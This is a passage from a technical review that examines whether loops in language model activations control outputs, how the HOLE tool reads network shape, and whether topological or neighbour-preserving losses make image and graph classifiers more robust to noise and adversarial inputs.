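Researchers can test whether later layers use a loop by moving a representation along it and checking the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days and months, the curve was a closed loop with its points in calendar order. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line.

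Along the loop, the model's answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days. The table shows how far the outputs differed from the model's normal ones, where lower is better. Letters and ages form open curves.

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
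| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the resulting path matched the loop with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The position on the loop therefore controls the answer at this layer.

The model may still compute the answer differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied the same model at layer 18 by copying part of an activation from one question to another. For example, copying "October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. The study concludes that the model adds in base 10 at this layer and does not rely on a circle specific to days or months. By contrast, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that in early layers, replacing only the circular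 part of the activation had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer. The model may therefore use circles to represent the day in the question and the day in the answer, and ordinary addition to get from one to the other.

A clean loop can also leave out information that the model represents in other directions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined activations at the weekday's name in prompts that also referred to the time of day. The main direction of variation accounted for 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of that was variation between hours. A topological loss that pulled all the activations onto a thin weekday ring could erase this information about the hour while making the loop more prominent.

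All these loops arose in ordinary training. No published study appears to have run such a test on a loop that a topological loss created, and the results above may not apply to those loops. A network could satisfy the loss by arranging two spare coordinates in a large circle and giving them zero weight in the next layer. The diagram would show a prominent loop, but moving along it would not change the network's output. An autoencoder with two-dimensional codes has no spare coordinates, so its decoder is more likely to use the loop. A researcher could check this by decoding points around the loop.

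### Reading the shape of a finished network

Someone who wants to know what an existing network has learned can measure its shape without retraining it. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, record the activations of each layer for a set of labelled inputs, compute the distances between them and follow the H0 clusters as the scale grows. Interactive diagrams show which classes merge and when. HOLE then picks one scale using two scores for N inputs, clusters Cₖ and classes Tⱼ:

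purity P = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|

homogeneity H = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|

Purity (P) falls when a cluster mixes classes, and homogeneity (H) falls when a class breaks into several clusters. HOLE uses the scale with the highest value of 0.7P + 0.3H.

Athreya and Rosen applied it to an image classifier with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 20 test images from each of the ten classes. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05, its lowest possible value, through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. This suggests that images of the same class group together only near the end of the network.

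The selection rule exaggerates how sudden the change is. If each of the 200 images forms its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, so the combined score is 0.715. A grouping with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 scores only 0.71, so HOLE would discard it and report a homogeneity of 0.05. The reported values could therefore hide partial grouping in the middle layers.

HOLE can also show changes that accuracy only partly reflects. Storing the classifier's weights with 8-bit precision lowered accuracy by 2 points, but homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The effect is less certain than it looks, because the unmodified network scored 0.77 rather than 0.71 at that layer in the earlier analysis.

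This approach avoids the main risk of training for shape, because no topological loss created the clusters that HOLE finds. But HOLE uses known labels to choose the scale, so it is better at locating expected classes than at finding unexpected groups. Its default measure, cosine distance, depends only on angles, which rotation preserves, so HOLE cannot show what a single neuron means. Athreya and Rosen leave out loops because they have not seen a case where loops helped to interpret a classifier, so HOLE would not detect the weekday circle in a language model.

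## Whether the representations become more robust

Robustness can mean at least four things. A network may learn well despite some wrong training labels, classify images correctly despite random corruption such as noise or blur, keep working on data from a new source, or withstand adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a network that tolerates random noise may still fail against an attacker, because random noise rarely changes an input in the most harmful direction, whereas an attacker searches for that direction.

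With noisy labels, Chen and colleagues' penalty gained at most 0.3 percentage points. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that mislabelled training images eventually form more persistent loops in a network's activations than correctly labelled ones, but they did not train a network to remove those loops.

### A simple boundary can pass close to every point

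The hope for adversarial robustness is that a classifier with a simple boundary will be harder to fool. Suppose a classifier of points in the plane computes the score

f(x, y) = y − A·sin(kx)

and predicts the class from its sign. Its decision boundary is the wave y = A·sin(kx). On any box taller than the wave, the boundary is a single curve and neither class region has a hole, so a penalty on extra components or loops is zero. But the wave crosses the line y = 0 at every multiple of π/k, so every point on that line lies within π/(2k) of the boundary. With k = 100 this distance is 0.016, and with k = 1,000 it is 0.0016. An attacker needs ever smaller changes as k grows, while the topology stays the same.

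Two other quantities determine how far a point is from the boundary. If f changes by at most L per unit of input distance, and x′ is any point on the boundary, then f(x′) = 0 and

|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

so x is at least |f(x)|/L from the boundary. L is called a Lipschitz constant of f. For the wave with A = 1 and k = 100, the steepest slope is about 100. The point on y = 0 directly below a crest has a score of −1, so the bound guarantees a distance of 0.01, and the true distance is 0.016.

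Topology does not limit |f(x)| or L. Chen and colleagues define the robustness of a boundary component as a change in the score, so halving the score everywhere lowers their penalty. But this halves both |f(x)| and L and moves no point farther from the boundary.

A complicated boundary can also be safe. If one class occupies 100 discs of radius 1 with their centres 4 apart, the boundary has 100 components, but a data point at the centre of a disc is 1 unit away from the boundary. The penalty would push towards removing 99 of these components.

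### Connected regions in vulnerable networks

Real image classifiers resemble the wave more than scattered islands. The path search in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* also tried to link ordinary images to adversarially altered ones that CaffeNet put in the same class, and it succeeded for all 1,000 pairs. An altered photograph that the network mistakes for a puma therefore lies in the same connected region as the real pumas, and a penalty on islands would not correct the mistake. Swaminathan and Akgün, whose program filled every loop it tried in six ImageNet classifiers, also note that a classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial images without having fragmented regions.

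The same 2017 study traced the vulnerability to curvature. Near CIFAR-10 images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few, and different images shared many of these curved directions. In two networks, 60% and 64% of the length of an average adversarial change lay within the space spanned by the 200 most curved shared directions, compared with 25% for random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses the same curvature to explain why a single small change can fool a network on most images. The standard defence, adversarial training, teaches the network to correctly classify training images that have been altered to cause errors. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), it produces boundaries that lie farther from most of the data and curve less. A boundary can change in both ways without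 gaining or losing components or loops.

### What the stability of diagrams does not protect

Another argument for robustness is that persistence diagrams are stable, meaning that they change only a little when the points move a little. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019) mentions earlier speculation that models relying on topological features might therefore resist attacks.

However, the theorem concerns movements of the codes, and the attacker changes the inputs. An encoder with Lipschitz constant K can move codes by up to K per unit of input distance, so shifting every input by r can change births and deaths by up to 2Kr. A topological loss does not limit K over the whole input space. The diagram also describes the cloud as a whole, so it stays the same if two codes from different classes swap places, even though the classifier then gets both inputs wrong.

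Fay and colleagues found that small features collapsed in a language model under attack. Here too, the collapse may accompany the error without causing it, so a network trained to prevent the collapse could still make the error.

An attacker can also target the persistence diagram, because the gradients used to train with a topological loss work equally well in an attack. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* introduced the first topological adversarial attacks. *Topo-ADV* (2026) uses a persistent homology objective to make barely visible changes to three-dimensional point clouds.

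### A persistence loss for graphs under attack

The most direct test of a persistence-based loss as a defence concerns graph neural networks. Arafat, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *When Witnesses Defend*, built a layer that computes persistence images around the best-connected nodes of a graph and combines them with the network's own features. They added a loss on the H0 diagram of a graph rebuilt from the resulting features:

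L_topo = Σ (d − b)^p · ((d + b)/2)^q

where the larger of p and q is 2. They argue that minimising this sum removes short-lived features and keeps the most persistent ones. But if two features have the same midpoint and p is positive, the formula charges more for the longer-lived one, so the loss alone does not favour keeping it.

The main attack, mettack, adds or removes edges before training, so the neural network learns from a damaged graph. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,485 nodes in seven classes, when the attacker changes 10% of the edges. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are standard graph neural networks.

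| Network | No attack, plain | No attack, with layer and loss | Attack, plain | Attack, topology from clean graph | Attack, topology from damaged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.87 | 83.83 | 70.39 | 73.41 | 71.31 |
| GAT | 84.25 | 86.07 | 72.63 | 75.80 | 73.74 |
| GraphSAGE | 81.00 | 83.63 | 70.92 | 81.19 | 73.57 |

The 10-point gain for GraphSAGE depends on computing the topological features before the attack, which gives the defended network a record of the undamaged graph. When the features come from the damaged graph, the gain falls to 2.7 points.

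The defended network is also more accurate without an attack, so even this smaller gain is not a gain in robustness. The attack lowers GraphSAGE's accuracy by 10.1 points and GCN's by 12.5, with or without the defence. It lowers GAT's by 11.6 points without the defence and 12.3 with it. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the defence reduces GCN's loss from 25.2 to 21.4 points, but it changes the losses for GraphSAGE and GAT by less than a point.

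These results also do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the experiments add the layer and the loss together, and Arafat and colleagues observe that the layer provides some robustness by itself. They compare their method with three other defences, but not with adversarial training. The attacker optimised the edge changes against a fixed GCN without the topological layer, so an attacker who knew about the layer might do more damage. The paper's introduction lists adaptive attacks among those the method withstands, but its appendix describes all the attacks as non-adaptive.

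The theoretical guarantees have problems too. The bound on how far an attack can move the final representation contains the Lipschitz constant of the graph network, so it is useful only if something else keeps that constant small. The bound also grows with the square of the attack's size, because the proof wrongly assumes that a product changes by at most the product of the changes in its factors. If one factor rises from 1 to 2 and the other stays at 3, the product changes by 3, but the product of the changes is 0. A correct bound would contain a term proportional to the attack's size.

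A second proof, of the loss's stability, assumes that every bounded function has a Lipschitz constant no larger than its bound. The function sin(kx) is a counterexample when k > 1, since its absolute value never exceeds 1 but its slope reaches k.

### Preserving neighbours during adversarial training

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, provide stronger tests on images, but their loss does not use persistent homology. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and they suspect this happens because it changes which images are neighbours in the representation. They train an ordinary network alongside the adversarially trained one. In each network, they use the similarities between representations to compute the probability that image i is a neighbour of image j, written p(i|j) for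 the ordinary network and q(i|j) for the adversarially trained one. The added loss penalises differences between p and q, and it updates only the adversarially trained network.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks here can change each colour value by up to about 8 out of 255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. The neighbour score is the accuracy of classifying clean CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours in the representation.

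| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Neighbour score | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.46 | 0.00 | 94.94 | 77.39 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 86.69 | 48.95 | 86.51 | 60.44 | 24.81 |
| Adversarial, with neighbour loss | 88.85 | 50.89 | 89.11 | 66.39 | 25.81 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 51.91 | 85.58 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| TRADES, with neighbour loss | 87.30 | 53.09 | 90.01 | 65.28 | 28.25 |

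The ordinary network has the best neighbour score but no adversarial robustness. Good structure among clean images therefore does not protect a network from attack, although copying that structure improves a network that adversarial training has already made robust. The gains are largest on clean images, as Mi and colleagues intended. With different training settings, the neighbour loss raised the accuracy of TRADES under attack by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. They used a single random seed for all their own runs and took the TRADES figures from earlier papers, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

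The attacks are appropriate for this defence. The neighbour loss is used only during training, so the trained classifier has no extra component for an attacker to work around, and most of the attacks in AutoAttack use the classifier's gradients.

Mi and colleagues also tried matching the cosine distances between images directly. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under attack by only 0.1 points, while matching neighbour probabilities raised it by 1.0. They explain that the two networks' representations differ too much for exact distances to be a practical target. A loss that matches death times would also have to match absolute distances, unless it first rescaled them.

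Adversarial training has continued to improve without topology. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 91.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 59.94% under PGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image along the gradient to increase the error. No published study appears to have trained an image classifier with a persistence-based loss on its representations and compared it with adversarial training under PGD or a similar attack. Such a study should also test the two combined, since the neighbour loss helped only as an addition.

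An autoencoder trained with a topological loss could also clean an input before a classifier receives it. *TopoReformer* (2025) uses one to protect text-recognition models, and describes this as the first use of topological autoencoders against adversarial inputs. It argues that they preserve strokes and loops, which matter for recognising letters. But the loss of Moor and colleagues compares distances between different images in a batch, so it does not measure whether the letter "o" in one image still has a hole. A convincing test would also let the attacker optimise through the autoencoder, because an attack computed on the text recogniser alone ignores the defence.

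### Corrupted images and shifted data

Corrupting the input images can break up the clusters that a topological loss is meant to control. Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a vision transformer using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and compression. At layer 11, the strongest Gaussian noise raised the number of clusters from 33 to 128, and a purity score computed for each class fell from 0.87 to 0.37. The overall purity of the clusters stayed above 0.9, so they conclude that classes split rather than merge. The evidence against merging is weaker, because very small clusters are almost always pure.

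A loss that keeps each class connected, like that of Hofer and colleagues, might counteract the shattering, but they tested it only on uncorrupted images.

Topology can help a classifier handle corrupted images when it is part of the input. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) adds topological descriptions of handwritten digits to a classifier that encodes each image as a very long vector. Adding them made the classifier much more accurate on corrupted digits. A convolutional network was more accurate than this classifier on clean digits but less accurate under several kinds of corruption. The method computes a new topological description for each corrupted image, whereas a topological loss is used only during training.

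Preserving the shape of the point cloud does not guarantee correct classification when the data shift. Suppose a representation has two clusters at 0 and 10 on a line, with the decision boundary at 5. If every code is 6 higher for data from a new source, the clusters lie at 6 and 16. All distances between codes and the persistence diagram are unchanged, but the classifier now puts both clusters in the same class. *Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry* (2026) accordingly bounds the error on new data by how far their distribution has moved from the reference distribution. It mentions earlier work that used topology-preserving maps to adapt models to new data, but it uses persistent homology only as a diagnostic.

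### Topographic regularisation

Topographic regularisation has a similar name but arranges the units of a layer instead of the inputs. It imitates the maps in the cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, placed the 121 units of one layer of a convolutional network on an 11 × 11 grid. One version of their loss penalises the average distance between the incoming weights of adjacent units, and another penalises adjacent units whose activations are poorly correlated. They trained ten networks for each setting on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

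The gains were clearest when random noise was added to the weights between this layer and the output. On both data sets, networks trained for similar weights kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks did. On MNIST they lost 5–10%, compared with 10–20% for networks trained for similar activations.

The gains under image noise were smaller. With white noise, pink noise or randomly blackened and whitened pixels, the weight-similarity networks matched or beat ordinary ones mainly at the strongest setting, λ = 3. The comparison divides each network's accuracy by its accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show differences in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks reached 78% on clean images and the weight-similarity networks 74–77%. If networks with clean accuracies of 74% and 78% both keep 60% of that accuracy under noise, they look equally robust, but the first is 2.4 percentage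 points less accurate on the noisy images.

Truong and Hasson did not test adversarial attacks, and their results are not evidence for topological losses. Shuffling the units on the grid while keeping their connections changes the topographic loss, because the units have new neighbours. It does not change the network's outputs, the Euclidean distances between its representations, or any persistence diagram computed from those distances. The topographic loss therefore constrains the arrangement of the units, which has no effect on a loss based on those diagrams. Truong and Hasson link the robustness to similar units carrying overlapping information in fewer effective dimensions, and this does not depend on whether the inputs form clusters or loops.
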